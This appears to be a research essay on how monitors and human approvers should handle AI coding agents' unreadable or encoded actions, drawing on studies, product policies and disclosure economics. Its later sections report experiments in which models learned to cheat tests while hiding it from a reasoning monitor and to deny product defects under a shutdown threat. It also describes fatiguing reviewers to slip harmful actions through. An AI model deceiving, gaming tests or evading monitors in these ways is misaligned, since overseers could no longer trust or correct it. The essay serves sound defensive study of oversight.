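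OpenAI describes approvals, denials and timeouts, but no separate outcome for an action the reviewer couldn't interpret. *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the code change that introduced the reviewer, made it score each action's risk and approve only actions that scored below 80. The system also blocked an action if the reviewer timed out or returned malformed output. In that version, a reviewer that couldn't understand the configuration still had to give a score, and the score didn't distinguish that failure from finding a danger.

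OpenHands, another platform for coding agents, makes this distinction. Its security analyzer rates each action as low, medium or high risk, or as "unknown" if it can't determine the risk. Whether the user has to approve the action depends on a separate policy, so a developer can treat "unknown" differently from "high".

An "unknown" label is useful only if the monitor recognises when to apply it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a language model that sorted 120 tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete files. Software sent any result with a confidence below 0.6 to the user, but only three tools fell below that level. Yet when Yan tested ten difficult tools several times each, five received different labels on different runs. In simulations of rules that banned one kind of action, the model let through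 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending low-confidence results to the user reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. A parser error or failed decoding is a more reliable reason to mark an action "unknown" than the model's low confidence.

### Whether people catch what the monitor misses

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers is the most direct evidence on whether people judge actions better than a monitor. The testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under study.

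They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The classifier wrongly allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped six of those, or about 5%. They stopped 15% of the commands it blocked. People therefore did no better on the commands the classifier missed, where escalation would depend on them most.

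Anthropic ran this study and sells the product the results favour. The testers saw no warning from a monitor about the command. The commands were also plainly dangerous rather than encoded. People might look harder at a strange string than at a familiar command, but they still couldn't read it.

People did much better in Yan's experiment, which had no connection to either company. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve or reject each action stopped 59.6% of those seven. They had only 18 decisions to make, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient, data or amount of money.

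Another group in the experiment saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, including all seven that overstepped. They approved those seven 46% of the time. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which 84% allowed. But 36% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch. Even when the monitor escalates the right actions and describes them clearly, the person may approve many of them.

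### Approving by habit

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The testers' results and the ways users avoid the prompts are better evidence that people approve without reading. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. For most of them, the rule covered a whole programming language such as Python, which can do almost anything. And 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

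*Let the Agent Do It?* attributes repeated approval partly to fatigue and pressure to deliver, and warns against treating it as a sign of trust. The prompts are also at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking permission. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. One agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

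If prompts wear people out, sending them more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 coding-agent actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After n reviews, where n is larger than C, the chance of catching one is

1 − 0.02 × (n − C)

but never less than 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% at the 35th review and only 20% from the 65th onward. Escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the monitor escalated the riskiest 64% and allowed the rest.

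Turan assumed this decline and did not measure it in people. The paid testers got worse over time, but they were poor reviewers from the start, so the real drop may be smaller and the real starting point much lower. The simulation still suggests that default refusal is risky, because if every unreadable string goes to a person, an attacker can tire that person with harmless ones. In Turan's model, 50 harmless actions gave a malicious one a 40% chance of approval when the monitor escalated 88% of routine actions, and zero chance when it escalated 26%.

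Some companies have reached similar conclusions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told the US government that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers. Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

### What the person needs to see

An escalation should contain the decoded content, the reason the monitor couldn't read the rest, and the action's likely effect. Suppose software has decoded all of a deployment's configuration except one encrypted block. The prompt could state that the action will replace the test server's settings, list the memory limits and addresses that will change, and show the encrypted block's name and size. It could add that the monitor has no key for the block, that the block might contain network settings that open the server to the internet,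 and that a backup from this morning can restore the old settings. The user can compare most of this with the original request in under a minute. A prompt with only the raw string and an "approve" button wouldn't give them the information they need to judge the action.

*Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing which resources the agent accessed and whether the user could recover from a mistake. People may engage more with this kind of information. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of permission prompts. Part of that gap must come from users who want a different plan, so the gap doesn't measure vigilance.

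Ordinary software should write as much of the explanation as possible, because the agent's description is weak evidence. The Singapore report mentions Google DeepMind's warning that attacks can use harmless-looking summaries to win a reviewer's approval. The prompt should therefore let the reviewer open the decoded text that the summary describes.

If the software couldn't decode anything, a person asked to approve the action can only guess. The software should request something the person can provide, such as the decryption key, the original settings file or the name of the supplier who sent it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents supports this by returning control to a person, who can change the action's values or add missing information before the action runs.

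An approval should also cover no more than the person saw. In Codex, OpenAI lets the user override a denial for one retry of the exact action, and the reviewer still checks that retry. An approval of one encoded configuration should not cover the next, even if the agent uses the same tool.

People can also review refusals later, if the software records them. Claude Code lists recent denials with the commands, and the user can select one to retry. But Anthropic says the list omits actions blocked because the classifier's answer couldn't be parsed. A developer who uses default refusal should record unreadable actions too, under their own heading, since they show which formats the monitor still needs to support.

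### Counting repeated retries

An agent that keeps submitting unreadable actions must eventually stop. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, and any allowed action resets the count of three but not the count of 20. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. On a long job where the monitor refuses every tenth action it checks, Claude Code returns to manual approval after 200 checks, while Codex never interrupts the agent.

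Claude Code already excludes some failures from these counts. When a separate safety filter prevents the classifier from answering, the agent gets a message saying that nobody has judged the action unsafe and that it should do other work instead of retrying. In a newer form of review that runs on Anthropic's servers, the turn ends after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

Unreadable retries should be counted separately, because they are weaker evidence of harm than repeated attempts at something the monitor judged dangerous. Suppose the monitor asks for plain text, and the next version is still unreadable in 10% of harmless cases and 50% of harmful ones. A second unreadable version then multiplies the odds of harm by five, which raises the probability from 0.2% to about 1%. That justifies a closer look, but about 99 out of 100 of these agents would still be doing harmless work. The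 percentages are invented, but a developer could use logs to measure how often harmless retries are unreadable.

Further failures should add less suspicion if they have the same cause. An agent with a signed configuration that it can't rewrite will fail every time, so the developer should count identical strings once. An agent that is asked for plain text and sends a different encoding deserves more suspicion, because it could change the format and still didn't make it readable. Timeouts shouldn't count, and neither should the Amharic email, because the agent can't write to that customer in another language.

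After two failed attempts, the software could block that action, let the agent continue with other tasks and send the case to a person. It shouldn't reward the person for approving the action. In Claude Code, once refusals reach the limit, approving the next prompted action switches automatic review back on, which gives a user in a hurry a reason to click "yes". The encoded configuration should stay blocked until somebody has read it, even if nobody answers the prompt.

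## Whether a standing refusal rule makes agents write readably

A standing refusal rule may change the harm rate among unreadable actions, which the refusal threshold treats as fixed. If an encoded configuration never runs, a harmless agent has a reason to send plain settings instead. Once enough agents have switched, fewer strings are encoded, and those that remain are more suspicious. This is the strongest argument for default refusal, because it implies that most wrong refusals will stop once agents adapt.

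### The disclosure argument

Economists developed this argument for sellers. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples and know that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but can be vague. A box labelled "at least six" must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label is empty. Buyers assume the worst that fits the label, so the seller does best by stating the exact number.

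Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't falsify them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer should respond with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman should disclose everything.

Suppose three equally common kinds of encoded action look alike to the monitor. Routine settings are harmful 0.01% of the time, changes to who may connect 0.1%, and scripts from unknown sources 5%.

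| Actions that are still encoded | Average harm rate |
|---|---|
| All three kinds | (0.01 + 0.1 + 5) / 3 ≈ 1.7% |
| Access changes and scripts | (0.1 + 5) / 2 ≈ 2.6% |
| Scripts only | 5% |

As each safer kind switches to plain text, the average for the rest rises.

The standing rule matters because a monitor allows or refuses an action instead of setting a price. If a harmful action does 30 times as much damage as a wrong refusal, the monitor should refuse when the probability of harm is above about 3.2%. The average for all three kinds of action is 1.7%, so a monitor that applied this threshold to the average would allow them all. Agents would then have no reason to make the safer kinds readable. Under a standing rule, the monitor refuses all three kinds anyway, which starts the process. Once only the scripts remain encoded, their 5% harm rate is above the threshold, so the monitor should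 refuse them even without the standing rule.

The refusal rule increases losses until enough agents start writing readably. With 1,000 actions of each kind, about 51 are harmful, and allowing everything does as much harm as 1,530 wrong refusals. Refusing everything before any agents switch to readable text nearly doubles that loss, to 2,950. After both safer kinds have switched, the loss falls to about 980, more than a third below the loss from allowing everything, even if reading the plain text never helps the monitor catch a harmful action. The rule does better than allowing everything only if at least 72% of the safer actions become readable, before counting the work of rewriting them.

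### Where the conditions fail

Grossman's result requires statements that take almost no effort to make and check. His contrasting example is a doctor's contribution to ulcer research, which a patient would need years of medical training to understand. An agent can easily write memory limits as plain text, but it can't rewrite a configuration that a supplier has signed. If half of the safer actions in the example can't be rewritten in a readable form, the harm rate among encoded actions reaches only 2.5%, and the rule loses more than allowing everything would. The Amharic email is an extreme case, since the customer needs it in Amharic.

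The content also has to be verifiable. Grossman notes that anyone can weigh a diamond, but a third party can't easily check a claim that a product will make the buyer happy. Similarly, a monitor can check plain settings, provided that the system runs exactly the text the monitor read, but it can't easily check an agent's account of an encoded string. Readable text can also conceal harm, for example if a polite status update carries a hidden password. If harmful actions can pass as routine ones, agents will write some of them in readable text, and the monitor's ordinary miss rate will determine how many get through.

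Grossman's second result covers qualities that are too hard to verify. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which anyone can observe. Buyers then become suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. The list of hosts in Claude Code's sandbox works similarly, because the agent accepts a limit that software enforces instead of proving what its command does. A developer could offer the same choice for the signed configuration by letting it run only on a server with no outside connections.

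Grossman's buyers know that the seller is informed, an assumption that lecture notes from Duke University (2025) state explicitly. An agent, however, may be passing on a string that it received from a server and can't decode. In that case, its failure to explain the string shows that it doesn't know what the string means, not that it is hiding something bad.

*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses a different exception, in which the sender is unsure what the audience prefers. An agent that can't predict which settings the monitor will object to is in a similar position. If encoded strings usually pass, plain text only gives the monitor more to object to. Refusing encoded strings by default removes the advantage of encoding, but agents still gain little from switching to plain text if the monitor also refuses many harmless settings written that way.

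Finally, the disclosure argument depends on incentives, so it is more convincing when applied to the people who maintain agents and tools than to the agent. A seller who says nothing loses money and can learn from it, but an agent loses nothing of its own and may start the next session with no record of the refusal. Within a session, it can read the refusal and resubmit the settings. For the change to last, somebody has to add the rule to the agent's instructions, redesign the tool to accept plain settings, or train the model. Maintainers have a reason to do this, because customers will complain about a deployment tool that constantly triggers refusals.

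### Fail-safe defaults

Computer security has a much older rule that a system should deny access unless there is a reason to permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this "fail-safe defaults" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

Their argument is partly that some mistakes are easier to notice than others. In a large system, designers will fail to consider some objects properly. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out a legitimate user, who soon reports it, whereas a bug in a mechanism that looks for reasons to refuse tends to allow access it should have blocked, which may never show up in normal use.

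This principle supports default refusal for agents, but wrong refusals may be harder to notice than Saltzer and Schroeder assumed. Unless somebody reviews the logged refusals, an agent can give up on part of a task without the user learning why. The principle also requires permission, not readability, so a system can follow it and still run an unreadable file if somebody has explicitly approved that exact file.

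Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings of possible trouble rather than absolute rules. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that denying access by default assumes a system whose purpose is to provide information. Denying someone a document leaves them no worse off than before, but they may be in danger if they can't control a machine. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack cut a heating system's internet connection. The heaters kept rebooting to restore it, which eventually shut down the heating. People had to disconnect the system by hand, and software that denied them control would have prolonged the cold. Refusing an agent's next action halfway through a migration could similarly do harm.

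### Bans on obfuscated code

Google's ban on obfuscated code in Chrome extensions, meaning code deliberately made hard to read, is closer to a rule about readability. The Chromium Blog post *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default* (2018) announced that new extensions could no longer contain such code or fetch it from the web. Developers had about 90 days to bring existing extensions into compliance, after which Google would remove any that still broke the rule from its store.

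Google gave two main reasons for banning obfuscated code. More than 70% of the malicious or rule-breaking extensions it blocked contained such code, which made reviews much more complicated. It also argued that honest developers would lose little, because extensions run on the user's own computer, where obfuscation can't protect the code from a determined reader and often makes the extension slower. Google still allowed minification, which shortens code by removing spaces and comments and abbreviating names. Minification usually makes code run faster, and although minified code is awkward to read, it is much easier to review than obfuscated code.

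The 70% figure doesn't show how suspicious obfuscation was, because that also depends on the share of harmless extensions that used it, which Google's announcement didn't give. Obfuscation would multiply the odds that an extension was bad by 14 if 5% of harmless extensions used it, but only by 2 if 35% did.

Microsoft offers a similar rule for scripts on Windows, but treats it more cautiously. The rule looks for suspicious properties in obfuscated scripts, but legitimate applications also obfuscate code to protect intellectual property or load faster, according to Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference*. Microsoft advises organisations to turn on a standard set of rules without extensive testing, but this rule isn't in that set. Microsoft recommends running it first in audit mode, which records what it would have blocked. Administrators can exempt files, folders and programs,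 or use a warning mode that lets users unblock a script for 24 hours. Exemptions can severely weaken the protection, because an exempt file runs with no record that the rule would have applied.

Security standards differ on how strictly to apply the rule. A US defence standard requires blocking, according to STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must be configured to block execution of potentially obfuscated* (2026). The benchmark in Tenable's *1.6.1.8 Ensure 'Configure Attack Surface Reduction rules'* recommends audit mode but also accepts blocking. The rule can also block legitimate software, and jlaundry.nz's *False-positive ASR Alerts* (2024) describes it blocking Microsoft's own Word.

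These precedents show that experienced security engineers sometimes refuse code because of its form, especially when its author can easily supply a readable version. None of these sources measured whether harmless authors wrote more readably as a result.

Human developers can also comply more easily than many agents. An extension developer usually has the original source code, knows what it does and needs to learn the rule only once, while an agent may have only the encoded string. But an agent with the original settings can rewrite them in seconds, and one change to its instructions can affect thousands of sessions. The same speed lets a compromised agent try many versions and learn what the monitor accepts, which is one reason to limit retries.

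### Refusals as a training signal

A developer may prefer to train the model to send readable actions from the start. In reinforcement learning, a refusal can lower the reward even if the developer adds no penalty, because the task counts as failed if the deployment never ran. The model can avoid refusals by sending honest plain text, but it can also learn to earn the same reward with text that merely looks acceptable to the monitor.

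For the experiments in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues trained a small coding model to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The model cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. They chose this version because it concealed its cheating, so the figures show that training can produce such a model, but they don't show how often it will.

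Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't completely solve the problem. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that training on outputs alone can still make reasoning misleading. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also learn to produce safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case rewarding the output reinforces both. The paper's two remedies achieved a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

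A model can learn to hide its plans from documents about monitoring. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which synthetic documents taught a customer-service model to hide product defects. Other documents described a monitor and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found such plans in its reasoning. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, yet the model denied defects in 55.6% of the relevant cases, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. An ordinary description of a refusal rule is much less pointed than these documents, but developers shouldn't assume that only rewards can teach a model to evade a monitor.

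Penalising only the form of an action is probably safer. If the training software lowers the reward when the configuration doesn't parse but ignores what the settings do, a harmful setting in plain text gets the same reward as a harmless one, so the model gains nothing by disguising it. The developer can save the monitor's judgments about content for deployment, but the training tasks would have to run in a sandbox without them. If refusing an action for its content made a task fail, the model would again have a reason to disguise harmful settings. None of these studies tested this approach.

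The penalty should also not apply to the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that training can teach a model to treat its chain of thought as a private space where it won't be punished. If so, penalising what the model writes there would remove a reason for it to be candid.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

The training that Anwar and colleagues used to recover readability lost to shorter reasoning needs no monitor. It rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer:

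reward = (1 / answer length) × log(P_own / P_average)

P_own is the answer's probability after its own chain of thought, and P_average is the answer's average probability over all the chains of thought sampled for that question. Suppose the probability is 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average is 0.3, and log(0.8 / 0.3) is about 0.98. If the probability is 0.8 after all four chains, the average is also 0.8 and the logarithm is zero.

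Two additions make the method more reliable. The software caps the highest rewards within each group, so the model gains more from improving its less informative reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which answers it gives after a given chain of thought. Without this penalty, the model could raise its score by inventing a private code, such as using one ordinary word whenever it was about to cheat.

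The table shows how the training affected the coding model that had learned to conceal its cheating. The last row is a comparison in which the model earned a reward just for writing longer reasoning.

| Training | Problems on which it cheated | Problems solved properly | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informative reasoning, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
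| Informative reasoning, without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

With the limit, the model cheated less and solved more problems, mostly because it switched to reasoning that already led to correct programs. The remaining cheating was also easier to detect, though the monitor still missed almost two thirds of it. Length explains little of the improvement in detection, since the model trained to write longer reasoning wrote about the same amount.

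The same method cut the customer-service model's denials from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained. Anwar and colleagues also trained a model that nobody had taught to conceal anything. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor predicted from partial reasoning whether the model's answer would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points, and a probe that read the model's activations improved by 3 to 9 points.

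However, informative reasoning isn't always readable. The reward depends on the model's own probabilities, so reasoning that only the model can follow could score as well as plain English. The limit discourages new private codes but wouldn't remove one the model already had. Anwar and colleagues say that separate work is needed on legibility, on monitors' mistakes, and on whether the gains survive further training and deliberate evasion. The method would also take a lot of computation for agents that take many steps. These experiments concern reasoning, so they don't show that a model trained this way would send plain settings instead of an encoded configuration.

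A developer who does train against a monitor might still use this reward to reduce the damage. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), combined this reward with rewards from the task and a monitor to keep the model from learning concealment.

Another proposal is to make models rely more on written reasoning. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues suggest training a model to stop its internal computation early on words that are easy to predict. They expect this to leave less room for hidden reasoning, but it is not a tested remedy.

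### Rewards from a monitor can also help

Training with a monitor can encourage disclosure, even though the coding model learned to avoid detection. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe how added information, hints or pressure in a prompt affected their answers. One method rewarded the model based on another model's judgments of its reasoning and answer. Two others trained it with guidance from a version of itself that had extra instructions. All three generally improved the scores of monitors that read the reasoning.

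Fu and colleagues also found that a common measure can exaggerate how well a monitor works. Suppose a misleading hint raises the share of wrong answers from 20% to 50%. The hint then caused at least 30 of every 50 wrong answers. If the monitor attributes 30 of the 50 to the hint, it may have found all 30 that the hint caused, or only ten of them plus the 20 others. Its detection rate for answers the hint caused could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, and the common measure gives 100%.

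The choice of bound can reverse a conclusion. In one test, training raised the score based on the upper bound by 12.45 points but lowered the score based on the lower bound by 6.22. A developer who looked only at the first score would have concluded that the training had worked.

Counting unreadable actions can mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose unreadable actions fall from 1% to 0.1% after the refusal rule takes effect. Harmless agents may have switched to plain text, as the disclosure argument predicts, or harmful actions may now look more ordinary. To find out which, the developer can have investigators check random samples of readable actions from before and after the change, using evidence not used in training, such as network records and changed files. If harm has become more common among readable actions, some harmful actions that would once have been unreadable are probably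 now being written to look ordinary.
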